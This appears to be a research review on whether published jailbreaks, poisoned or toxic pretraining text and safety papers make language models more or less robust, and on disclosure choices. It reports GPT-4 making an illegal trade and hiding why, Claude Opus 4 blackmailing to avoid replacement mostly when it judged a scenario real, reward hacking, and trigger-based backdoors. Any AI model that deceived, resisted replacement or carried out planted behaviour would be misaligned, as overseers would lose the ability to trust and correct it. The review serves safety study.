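The same jailbreak can succeed at very different rates on the same model depending on the system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested system prompts that described ordinary personalities and had nothing to do with safety. On Llama-2-7B, an instruction to behave conscientiously raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. On another model, a different attack's success rate fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under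 any of the instructions.

Park and colleagues tested seven fairly old open-weight models, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. But companies routinely give the same model different standing instructions for different products, so a prompt that fails in the developer's default chat may still work in a customer's application.

Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on how good the attacker is. Han and colleagues used an attacker model with only 7 billion parameters and started it from examples of a single style of jailbreak. A stronger attacker with more attempts might have found prompts that it missed. When a maker reports that a new model resists published jailbreaks, the result means little unless the maker also says whether the attacker could revise its prompts, how many attempts it had and which safeguards were running.

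### How to test whether publication was the cause

To separate the effect of publication from general improvement, a researcher could collect jailbreaks published shortly before the new model's training cut-off (the date after which its developer added no more data) and similar ones published shortly after it. Only the first group could have entered the training data. The researcher would try both groups on the new model and on an older model whose training ended before any of them appeared.

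Suppose jailbreaks published before and after the cut-off both succeed 60% of the time on the older model, but on the new model the earlier group succeeds 15% of the time and the later group 40%. The later group's fall of 20 percentage points would reflect general improvements or chance differences between the models, which apply to both groups. The earlier group's additional fall of 25 points would be the estimated effect of publishing those jailbreaks in time for training. If both groups fell to 15%, the new model would be more resistant, but there would be no sign that publishing the earlier group had helped.

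The comparison works only if the two groups of jailbreaks are similar. People tend to publish jailbreaks that work on current models, so they may have developed the later ones against the new model itself. That would make the later ones more successful for a reason unrelated to the training data. Choosing jailbreaks that work equally well on the older model does not remove this problem, because the later ones could still suit the new model better.

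Comparing a jailbreak's publication date with a model's training cut-off can also mislead. A developer may add examples in post-training after its announced pretraining cut-off, learn about a jailbreak privately before anyone publishes it, or update a classifier after the model's training has ended. The test therefore needs access to the model without its classifiers and records of which jailbreaks the developer had received and when. Outside researchers could do most of this with an open-weight model if its developer released the training data.

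The requests should also be new to both models. The experience with HarmBench suggests that a model may otherwise refuse a request because it recognizes it from the published test, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the refusal to the publication of the jailbreak.

Researchers could make the comparison more reliable by choosing at random what to publish. They could develop several kinds of mild jailbreak before the cut-off, publish some of them and keep the rest secret until the next model came out. They would need to assign whole kinds of technique to each group rather than individual prompts, because Han and colleagues found that training on some role-play jailbreaks also protected models against new ones. If the published and secret groups contained prompts of the same kind, both might stop working, and the comparison would not show the benefit of publication.

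This version would need many techniques, because one or two could easily fail by chance. The jailbreaks would also have to be weak enough, or the requests harmless enough, that publishing them put nobody at serious risk. The results would therefore be least informative about powerful universal jailbreaks, which makers may treat quite differently from a mild trick on a public forum.

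## Whether attack text in pretraining data makes a model more resistant

In pretraining, unlike post-training, nobody pairs a scraped jailbreak with a refusal, so such text may well do some harm. But several experiments suggest that a model trained on some harmful text is easier to make safe afterward than a model trained on none. Most of these experiments used toxic or generally harmful text rather than jailbreaks, so it is hard to judge how far their results apply.

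### How harmful text could help

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers, so that hostile text lies further along one direction and legal text further along another. A model has to represent far more properties than its space has dimensions, which means that the directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure the "entanglement" of a property by its largest overlap with any other:

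*E* = max |*v* · *w*|,

where *v* is the direction for that property, *w* can be the direction for any other property, and both have length 1. A score of 0 means that the property is at right angles to all the others, and a score near 1 means that the model can hardly separate it from at least one of them.

Suppose the direction for toxic text is 30 degrees away from the direction for harmless slang. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, so pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.87 units away from slang. If the angle were 80 degrees, the same push would move it only 0.17 units away from slang.

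Li and colleagues first tested whether rare properties are more entangled than common ones, using a toy model that had to fit 12 properties into four dimensions. Common properties had an entanglement of about 0.8. Rare ones scored higher, but their scores fell toward 0.8 as the researchers added examples of them.

If larger models work the same way, a model that has seen more harmful text represents it more distinctly, so post-training can link refusal to that representation with less effect on harmless text. A model that has seen very little harmful text may still be able to produce it, but post-training can't target it as precisely.

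### Adding toxic text

To test this in a real language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. Every version's training data included the same clean web text, about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of each version's data. They trained each version twice.

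Simple classifiers recognized toxic text only about one percentage point better on average from the 25% version's activations than from the clean version's. But the 25% version had more parts whose activations let the classifiers identify it very accurately. Those parts matter most for steering, which shifts a few selected activations away from toxicity while the model writes.

Without steering, adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic. On one test, the version with 10% 4chan text had a toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for the clean version. With weak steering, the 10% version scored 16.3 and the clean version 36.3. The two steered versions still predicted ordinary text about equally well, so the 10% version's lower score was not simply a result of worse writing. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text and was less effective when the share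 was higher.

Companies rely more on post-training than on steering, and the benefit after post-training depended on the method. After training on example answers, the 10% version scored 37.6, barely better than the clean version's 39.3. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the 10% version scored 27.5 and the clean version 38.9.

The evidence on jailbreaks is much weaker. Li and colleagues ran an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time on the clean version and 82% on the 10% version, so the toxic text alone gave no protection. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests. If both versions were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in eight, according to a simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent.

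Strong steering also damaged ordinary text prediction more in the 10% version than in the clean version, so some attacks may have failed because the model could no longer write a coherent answer. The experiment did not test jailbreaks after preference training, which would have been closer to what companies do.

### Removing facts and removing behavior

If harmful text can help, removing it might make a model easier to jailbreak. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of this, although its main result was that filtering pretraining data works very well for another purpose.

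"Deep Ignorance" describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens after documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons were removed. The stricter of the two filters removed between 8% and 9% of documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed biology. They also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Safeguards added after pretraining held up for less than a tenth as long.

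O'Brien and colleagues then ran jailbreaks on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). One had trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and both had later learned to follow instructions. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which put examples of the unwanted behavior in the prompt, and only slightly more resistant to further training meant to make it harmful. Both models were fairly resistant to two other kinds of attack.

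O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A technical fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot easily guess it. Complying with a harmful request is a general behavior. A model can learn to answer any request from the many harmless conversations that remain after toxic pages are removed. The filter may mainly remove examples that would have helped the model recognize harm.

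They present this explanation as a hypothesis, and their comparison cannot confirm it. The models in the two experiments differed in size, training data and filters, and one set of tests measured knowledge while the other measured compliance. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against assuming that the result for the two small models holds for large ones.

Even facts can be hard to remove if a model can work them out from other facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* with invented medical facts. They classed a statement that a drug causes heart failure as acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects, but classed a statement naming the drug as a way to cause heart failure as harmful. They removed every harmful statement from a small model's pretraining data, but the model could still reverse the acceptable ones, and one attack got harmful answers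 30.6% of the time.

Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes reduced that to nearly zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. So removing facts may work only if the filter also removes the related facts from which a model could infer them, and the model can lose a lot of useful knowledge as a result.

If a jailbreak corpus includes answers, they may contain dangerous facts, which a developer has good reason to filter out of pretraining data. Filtering out the prompts doesn't deprive attackers of anything, because they supply their own prompts and a model can fall for a jailbreak it never saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar limit with biology. Their filtered models had never learned the material, but could still use a passage containing the answer to a question when given one.

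### Text that explains the harm

Only some published jailbreaks come with an explanation of the attack. Maini and colleagues provide the best evidence that the explanation matters, although they studied harmful web pages in general, not jailbreaks specifically.

The researchers used a language model to rewrite harmful pages so that they explained the harm. For example, one page displayed a postcard of a lynching as a historical souvenir. The rewritten version was a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened. The researchers turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into educational articles.

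All the models went through the same kind of safety training and at first refused nearly all plain harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then trained them on harmless math problems, which is known to weaken safety training, and measured how often the models answered harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
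| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational articles | 20.0% |

The higher rate for the safest text fits the idea that a model needs some exposure to harm, but chance could also explain it. When Chang and colleagues compared two sets of pretraining data using one small model for each, they got the order of vulnerability wrong 23.4% of the time. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much harder to explain by chance.

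The result still does not isolate the effect of an explanation, because the rewriting both added an explanation and removed the original harmful wording, and each later row added more text. A clean test would keep the harmful passage unchanged and vary only the text beside it.

Maini and colleagues came closer to that with warning tags, which they inserted at random points in harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, a modified procedure considered several continuations at each step and dropped the half most likely to lead to the tag. After the mathematics training, the model answered about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tag only in post-training. The tag was therefore more durable when the model learned it during pretraining, but the benefit also depended on the modified procedure.

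*Beyond Safe Data* tests more regular labels. Li, Tang and colleagues split pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and added a short verdict after each one, stating whether it was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. Their post-training used the same format, so the finished model added verdicts to its own answer as it generated it, and stopped if a verdict was "unsafe". This needed no special procedure for choosing continuations.

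A 1.7-billion-parameter model that saw verdicts in pretraining recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for one that saw them only in post-training. The first model also resisted attacks better. Its advantage in recognizing unsafe responses may shrink at larger sizes, because the model without verdicts in pretraining improved quickly as it grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

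The protection also depended on who controlled the model. When the researchers deliberately trained it on harmful examples, it answered 79.5% of harmful requests. That fell to 7% when they also mixed in some of the original safety data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. A provider that controls the model can take both measures, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out.

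### When the text appears in training

Developers can also control when a model sees harmful text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this timing using the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from Maini and colleagues. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding this material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. The models saw only safe text until the material was added.

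When the models wrote in the ordinary way, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest results immediately after pretraining, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. This agrees with the earlier result but does not independently confirm it, since the two research teams overlap and used much of the same data. The reported error ranges come from sampling each model's answers repeatedly, so they do not show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

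Introducing the safety material earlier made safe and harmful text easier to separate in the model's activations, as the proposed mechanism predicts. But when the models generated text normally, the timing did not noticeably affect how easily an automated attack jailbroke them. It mattered only with the procedure that avoided the warning tag. Even then, the models that started after 20% or 60% resisted best, although starting at the beginning had produced the clearest separation. A distinct representation of harm may therefore be useful, but it does not protect a model unless post-training or the generation procedure uses it.

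Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closest to testing attack-like text together with commentary. They made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One kind consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. Some of this text came from tests in which people deliberately tried to get harmful output. The other five kinds were mathematics, synthetic educational text, prose about values and how AI models should behave, and two types of web text.

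All six copies then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They now refused about equally often, so an ordinary safety test would have shown no benefit from the unsafe drafts and critiques. A difference appeared after preference training for general helpfulness, which tends to erode refusal. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished on ordinary web text, but by only 24.0 points in the copy that finished on the drafts and critiques. The researchers repeated the post-training three times with similar results and found the same pattern in a second family of models.

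The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. Prose about how a model should behave was apparently not enough without examples of harmful requests and answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text about AI to the training data improves a model's later behavior. The two results may not conflict, because that paper studied general alignment rather than the loss of refusal during preference training.

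The order of the training text also mattered. When Lu and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, the safety text protected refusal only if it came last. This weakens the idea that scraped jailbreaks harden models by accident, because a developer that scrapes the web in bulk does not usually train on the jailbreaks last.

### From harmful text to jailbreaks

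No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of jailbreak text in pretraining while keeping everything else the same. Toxic text is an imperfect substitute because its harm is usually visible in the wording, whereas many jailbreaks disguise the harmful request. A model that represents abuse more distinctly may be no better at detecting disguised requests.

Lu and colleagues used text that was closer to an attack, but every harmful scenario came with a critique or revision somewhere in the training data. They did not train a copy of the model on the unsafe drafts alone, so their results don't show how much of the protection came from the harmful text and how much from the corrections. They also measured refusal of plainly worded harmful requests rather than resistance to jailbreaks.

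A direct test would need at least four versions of the same pretraining data: one without jailbreaks, one with jailbreak prompts alone, one with prompts followed by harmful answers, and one with the same prompts and answers followed by an explanation of the attack. All the models would get the same post-training and then be tested on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the data. If results varied between runs as much as they did for Chang and colleagues, each version would need roughly eight pretraining runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 percentage points. That is affordable for models with one billion parameters but not for commercial ones, so the test would still leave open whether the result holds for much larger models.

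The existing experiments also used far more text than one publication could supply. Piet and colleagues released 3,900 jailbreaks, which would come to about 4 million tokens even if each prompt were 1,000 tokens long. That is less than 1% of what Lu and colleagues used in the last stage of pretraining, and about 0.02% of the clean text in the 4chan experiment. Lu and colleagues found that the protection almost disappeared when the safety text was only a few hundredths of a percent of the training that came before it. Four million tokens would be about 0.0001% of a 4-trillion-token training set.

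Copies and discussions of a famous jailbreak would add to that, and many publications together could matter more than any one of them. But a developer that wants the benefit does not have to wait for published jailbreaks. Maini and colleagues generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten harmful text themselves and could choose the explanation that went with it. The possible benefit to pretraining is therefore a weak reason to publish a working jailbreak, especially one without an explanation.

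## Whether attack text in pretraining data teaches a model to comply or to attack

Text that helps a model recognize harm could also have four harmful effects. A model that often sees a jailbreak followed by a harmful answer may learn to respond the same way. A model may also learn enough about attacks to write new ones. It may come to expect AI systems to misbehave, and so misbehave itself. And it may recognize published safety tests, so that its results no longer show how it behaves elsewhere. The evidence for these effects varies a lot in strength, and little of it comes from actual jailbreaks.

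### A test prompt that models may have memorized

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* (2026) claims most directly that publication makes models comply. Aithos studied a prompt that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in November 2023, which gives a model an opportunity for illegal insider trading. In the original research, GPT-4 often made the trade and hid the reason when questioned.

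Aithos wrote 200 rewordings of the prompt, of which 50 were much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran every version 100 times on each of eight models and counted how often the model made the trade. On the published wording, Meta's Llama 3.3 made the trade in over 85% of runs and Alibaba's Qwen 3 in about 31%. Both rates were near zero on the much shorter versions. Qwen 3 also nearly always refused the much longer ones, but Aithos gives conflicting accounts of how Llama 3.3 responded to them. Claude Sonnet 4 did not make the trade under any wording.

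Aithos concludes that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 understand the rule against insider trading but fail to apply it when given the published prompt, probably because the prompt was in their training data. Both models' training data extends past the prompt's publication date, although some of the dates Aithos used are community estimates.

The results could also have a simpler explanation, that the published wording is unusually effective. Claude Haiku 3 showed a weaker form of the same pattern, even though its training data ends before the prompt appeared. Aithos suggests that in such cases the prompt's length, structure and framing happen to draw out the behavior well. If that explains Haiku 3, it could explain the newer models too. The prompt became well known because it worked on GPT-4, so it would not be surprising if it also worked on other models and most rewordings weakened it.

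Qwen 3 made the trade about as often on rewordings of similar length as on the published text. If it were reacting to memorized wording, it should have made the trade more often on the exact text. Llama 3.3 fits the memorization theory better, since its rate was highest on the exact text and varied little between runs. The much shorter versions may simply have left out details that put pressure on the model. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had at least as much opportunity to see the prompt as the other two, so exposure alone does not produce the blind spot.

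A better test would add a second, unpublished scenario, adjusted until it worked as well as the published one on a model trained before November 2023. If Llama 3.3 then made the trade far more often in the published scenario, exposure would be the likely cause.

Even that result would not transfer directly to jailbreaks. The insider-trading prompt tests whether a model breaks the law when it has a reason to, and contains no attempt to get past a safeguard. If training did make Llama 3.3 worse, the model may have learned from reading that GPT-4 made the trade rather than from the prompt.

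### Compliance planted on purpose

Research on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants text in a model's training data, gives better evidence about cause and effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to training on jailbreak prompts with answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For one set of models, 0.1% of this text consisted of conversations in which a harmful request ended with a trigger (a fixed string of characters) and the assistant complied.

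After ordinary post-training, including safety training, the trigger did not consistently make these models give more harmful answers than models trained on clean data, even though their pretraining data contained 100 million tokens of planted examples of compliance. That is about 25 times the estimated size of the jailbreak corpus that Piet and colleagues released.

Three other planted behaviors did survive post-training: writing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt, and favoring a particular product or false fact. One likely reason for the difference is that post-training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which counteract the planted compliance, but nothing that trains a model not to write gibberish after an odd string.

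The result is less reassuring for larger models. The trigger still changed the models' behavior, often making them answer harmful requests with incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full pattern, and that a more capable model might give a coherent harmful answer.

### How few documents can matter

A single publication makes up a tiny share of a modern training set, but that share may be a poor measure of its effect. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In each model's training data, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20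 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A corpus of 3,900 jailbreaks would make up a similar share, 0.0001%, of a 4-trillion-token training set, and it contains many more documents. Taken alone, the comparison suggests that one published corpus could be enough to change a model.

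A model gets a much less consistent lesson, though, from 250 ordinary pages about jailbreaks than from 250 documents planted to teach one response. The planted documents all contained the same trigger followed by the same kind of output, and the trigger appeared nowhere else, so no other text taught the model a different response to it. Published jailbreaks vary in wording and in the output they are meant to produce. Some pages show a model complying, while others show it refusing, explain the attack or report that it no longer works. The words in a jailbreak also occur in many harmless documents.

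The most famous jailbreaks are a partial exception. When thousands of people copy a long prompt word for word and post the compliant answers, the prompt starts to resemble a trigger. The compliance would still have to survive safety training, and the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted tendency to switch languages.

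The researchers did get harmful compliance when they planted examples in fine-tuning data. A safety-trained model fine-tuned on these examples answered harmful requests that included the trigger. As in pretraining, success depended mainly on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data. Unchecked jailbreak conversations are therefore riskier in post-training data than similar pages are in pretraining data.

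Newer work shows that some planted behavior can last through the whole training process. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted text only in the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as computer-using agents. The agents still carried out a fixed harmful action when a trigger appeared, and the effect grew with model size up to 4 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Prose that stated the rule linking the trigger to the action worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it.

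That last finding matters because research papers and news articles mostly use prose to describe what models do. A developer who filters out only jailbreak transcripts might miss text with a stronger effect. But the effect was weak with only 2,500 planted documents, when the agent took the action on 1.4% of test prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues also studied only a fixed action, and they leave open whether planted text could teach more flexible behavior as durably. Answering any harmful request would be far more flexible than repeating one action.

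### How much text survives collection

Only some of the text on the web reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach one. They inserted comments into stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the text extraction and filtering steps that developers use for open training sets.

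About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying these gives about 0.13% of all pages. If someone posts a jailbreak on a page that already has comments, only the last two steps apply, so each copy has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data. Papers and code repositories may go through different filters.

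Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor. The text shifted the models' preferences, but post-training removed more of the effect in the larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. The results may differ because one experiment tried to change a general preference and the other tied an action to a specific trigger. A jailbreak that many people copy exactly is more like the trigger, while general discussion of jailbreaking is more like the text about companies. If so, post-training may remove most of what larger models learn from the discussion but less of what they learn from a widely copied prompt. Nobody has tested this with jailbreaks.

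### A jailbreak that came through web search

People sometimes cite a case from early 2025 as proof that published jailbreaks have already poisoned a model's training data. Months after posting jailbreak text on public web pages, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used it to make Alibaba's new Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics. According to The Stack, some observers described this as training-data poisoning.

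But Pliny said the model found the text through its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified the attack as a form of prompt injection. The text had been online long enough that it could also be in the training data, but the attack did not depend on that. Running the same prompt with search turned off would help show which explanation is right, since a model that had learned the response in training would not need the page.

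Retrieved attack text and learned behavior need different fixes. A company can stop a model from retrieving a page, or screen what it retrieves, without retraining it. If the model has learned the behavior, removing the page doesn't change that model. Filtering the training data doesn't protect against retrieval, because the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt.

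Retrieval is probably the easier route for an attacker too. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs told The Stack that planting text in the sources a model consults would be much easier than getting it into a major developer's training data. It also works much faster, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a new model.

### Learning to write attacks

A model that has read many jailbreaks might write them for users who could not write their own. This harm would be different from complying with jailbreaks, since a model could refuse every known jailbreak and still be good at writing new ones.

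Models can write attacks with help. Peng and colleagues had models imitate jailbreaks, and Han and colleagues and OpenAI built automated attackers. But in each case the researchers supplied an example, a training process or both, so these results don't show what a model would produce from its pretraining alone.

A direct test would compare two models that were identical except that one had seen published attacks in pretraining. Researchers would ask each model for jailbreaks without giving it any examples, then measure how many worked on a third model and how many copied a published technique. No such experiment has been found so far. The nearest evidence comes from O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues, who removed text about evading AI safety measures from pretraining data. They found that the models knew much less about the subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

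The result makes it plausible that public writing about attacks contributes to what models know about them, though a model that knows about a technique may not be able to use it. The result also suggests that developers can filter out much of this knowledge without making a model generally less useful.

Adding a warning to the text may not prevent a model from learning its content. In the experiment with invented medical facts, Li and colleagues also kept the harmful statements but rewrote them to describe the outcome as dangerous. One attack then got harmful answers 43% of the time, compared with 30.6% when they deleted the statements. A paper that condemns a jailbreak while describing it in detail may likewise teach a model how the jailbreak works, even if it also helps the model recognize harm.

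Training on published attacks may still add little to the harm of publishing them. As soon as an attack is published, a user who wants a model to write attacks can paste it in as an example or let the model search for it, without any further training. Pretraining matters more when the model has no web access or the user doesn't know what to look for.

### Taking on the behavior that text describes

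Models may also learn how an AI system is supposed to behave from what people write about AI. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what different kinds of characters do. When post-training or a prompt then gives it the role of an AI assistant, it may draw on the pretraining text about AI assistants. If much of that text shows them being tricked into helping criminals, the model may be more likely to behave that way.

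*Alignment Pretraining* reports the largest controlled test of this idea. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary text and the second on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the third and fourth, they used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. The third model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth's showed them behaving well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in a second set, drawn from a textbook.

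| Pretraining data | Bad action chosen, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad action chosen, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Although there were about 2,780 documents about badly behaved AI for each covered scenario, they raised the share of bad choices by only six percentage points and did not change results on the textbook questions. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time, so a score of 51% shows no clear preference for it.

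After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in post-training, much as toxic text did in the 4chan experiment. But they also found that adding the documents only near the end of pretraining increased bad choices more, and that some of this increase could last through post-training.

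The filtered model gives more reason for concern, because removing most discussion of AI from its pretraining data reduced bad choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This suggests that ordinary writing about AI influences a model before post-training. However, the filter removed many kinds of text, including science fiction, so the result doesn't show whether accounts of jailbreaks contributed. The researchers also trained each model only once because pretraining is expensive, so some of the difference may be chance.

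The documents about well-behaved AI had the strongest effect. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. A developer worried about what people write about AI can therefore do more by adding such documents to the training data than by relying on people to stop publishing bad examples. Adding the documents reduced average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

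These questions measure what a model chooses in a described situation when nobody is trying to trick it, not how well it resists jailbreaks. The amount of text also matters. The synthetic documents about bad behavior came to about 5.5 billion tokens, more than a thousand times the size of the corpus that Piet and colleagues released.

Other evidence suggests that a model can absorb a claim from documents without changing its behavior much. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores its work. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave in other ways too. To try to prevent this, the study trained a model on documents stating that reward hacking was compatible with good behavior. The model came to express this belief and held to it even in debate, but the misbehavior still spread. Putting a similar message in the training prompts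 prevented most of the spread.

### Whether safety papers instruct future models

*When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the concern to safety research in general. Researchers publish papers on how models misbehaved, which prompts revealed the misbehavior, and how monitors detected it. Developers then scrape these papers, along with the code, news stories and forum threads about them. According to the essay, this gives later models an "adversarial training manual" that teaches them which behavior arouses suspicion and how to hide it.

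The essay contains no experiment of its own. Its main evidence is a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of cases where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of cases where it concluded that it was being tested. This is good reason to worry about models that recognize tests, but it does not show that they learned to do so from safety papers. A capable model may notice that a scenario is artificial without having read about similar ones. The cases were also grouped by what the model concluded, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

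In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project argues that text about misbehaving AI matters only under unusual conditions, when the text is very prominent in the training data and little later training targets the behavior. The group also points out that any one text is a tiny share of the training data, because models learn from almost everything people have written. It has an interest in this conclusion, since it publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, including AI 2027.

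The weak effect of the documents about badly behaved AI supports the first part of this reply. The second part needs a qualification, because the planted-document experiments show that a few hundred texts can matter if they all teach the same narrow response, which an ordinary safety paper doesn't do. But the reply is mostly about whether models imitate the behavior they read about, and the essay is also about what they know. A single detailed account of a monitoring system could be useful to a model even if it didn't change the model's inclinations.

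*Alignment Pretraining* says that detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching, and considers this a possible reason to filter such text. Filtering lets people keep publishing, but it relies on every developer doing it and doesn't stop a model from finding the same paper through search. Keeping the research secret would deprive other safety researchers of it, and the essay itself acknowledges that they need to share failures to fix them.

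For jailbreaks, the argument applies more to descriptions of defenses than to the prompts themselves. A model can learn little from a jailbreak prompt about how its developer monitors it. It could learn more from a paper that explains which features a safeguard classifier detects, or which signs reveal that a model is being tested.

### When published tests stop working

The best-supported of the four harms is that published material makes safety tests less informative. The HarmBench experiments suggested that a model can look safer on published requests than it is on new ones. A model can also look less safe than it is. If Aithos is right about Llama 3.3, exposure made the model perform worse on the published prompt than on most other versions of it.

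A developer therefore can't correct a contaminated score by assuming the model is always a little less safe than it looks. A tester would report a 31% violation rate for Qwen 3 using only the published insider-trading prompt, but almost no violations using only the much shorter versions. Neither result describes the model's general behavior, whether contamination or the wording caused the gap.

Aithos recommends testing many rewordings of each prompt and keeping some prompts private. Rewording helps if a model has memorized exact text, but not if it recognizes the whole scenario. Private prompts address both problems as long as they stay private. Comparing a model's results on published and private prompts, with an older model as a baseline, can also reveal contamination.

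## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it in full, report it privately, describe it in general terms, or say nothing. A private report may be enough to get the jailbreak blocked, and a general description may be enough to warn other people. The right choice depends on whether the finding is new, how much harm it makes possible, whether makers can fix it, and how many makers it affects.

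### Whether the finding is new

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) argues that most academic papers on jailbreaks no longer teach anyone much. It compares the field to ImageNet, an image recognition contest, because researchers compete for slightly higher attack success rates. It recommends distinguishing work that reveals a new kind of weakness from work that finds a better way to exploit a well-known one. Researchers know that role-play can get past safeguards, so another fictional scenario adds little. Showing that a small change defeats a patch also adds little, since patches seldom remove the underlying weakness.

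The essay cites research on buffer overflows as an example for jailbreak research to follow. A buffer overflow is a common flaw in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. After an early paper explained how to exploit the flaw, the contributions that mattered were new kinds of exploit and new defenses, and academics did not write hundreds of papers on minor variations. In jailbreak research, the essay still supports attacks on defenses whose developers claim they are robust, and studies of new kinds of system, such as AI agents.

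The version on ICLR Blogposts, a site run by a machine learning conference, adds replies from colleagues. Some said researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help decide. Others said even incremental papers draw people into the field and add knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. The essay largely accepts both points. Colleagues also pointed out that AI systems are becoming harder to jailbreak. The essay answers that most of this progress comes from closed products, whose many hidden parts also make that progress harder for outsiders to measure.

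Novelty is a reasonable test for whether to publish a research paper, but a poor one for whether to report a jailbreak to the model's maker. Timm and colleagues combined simple public techniques and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two flagship models. Those jailbreaks relied on no new kind of weakness, but the makers clearly needed to know about them.

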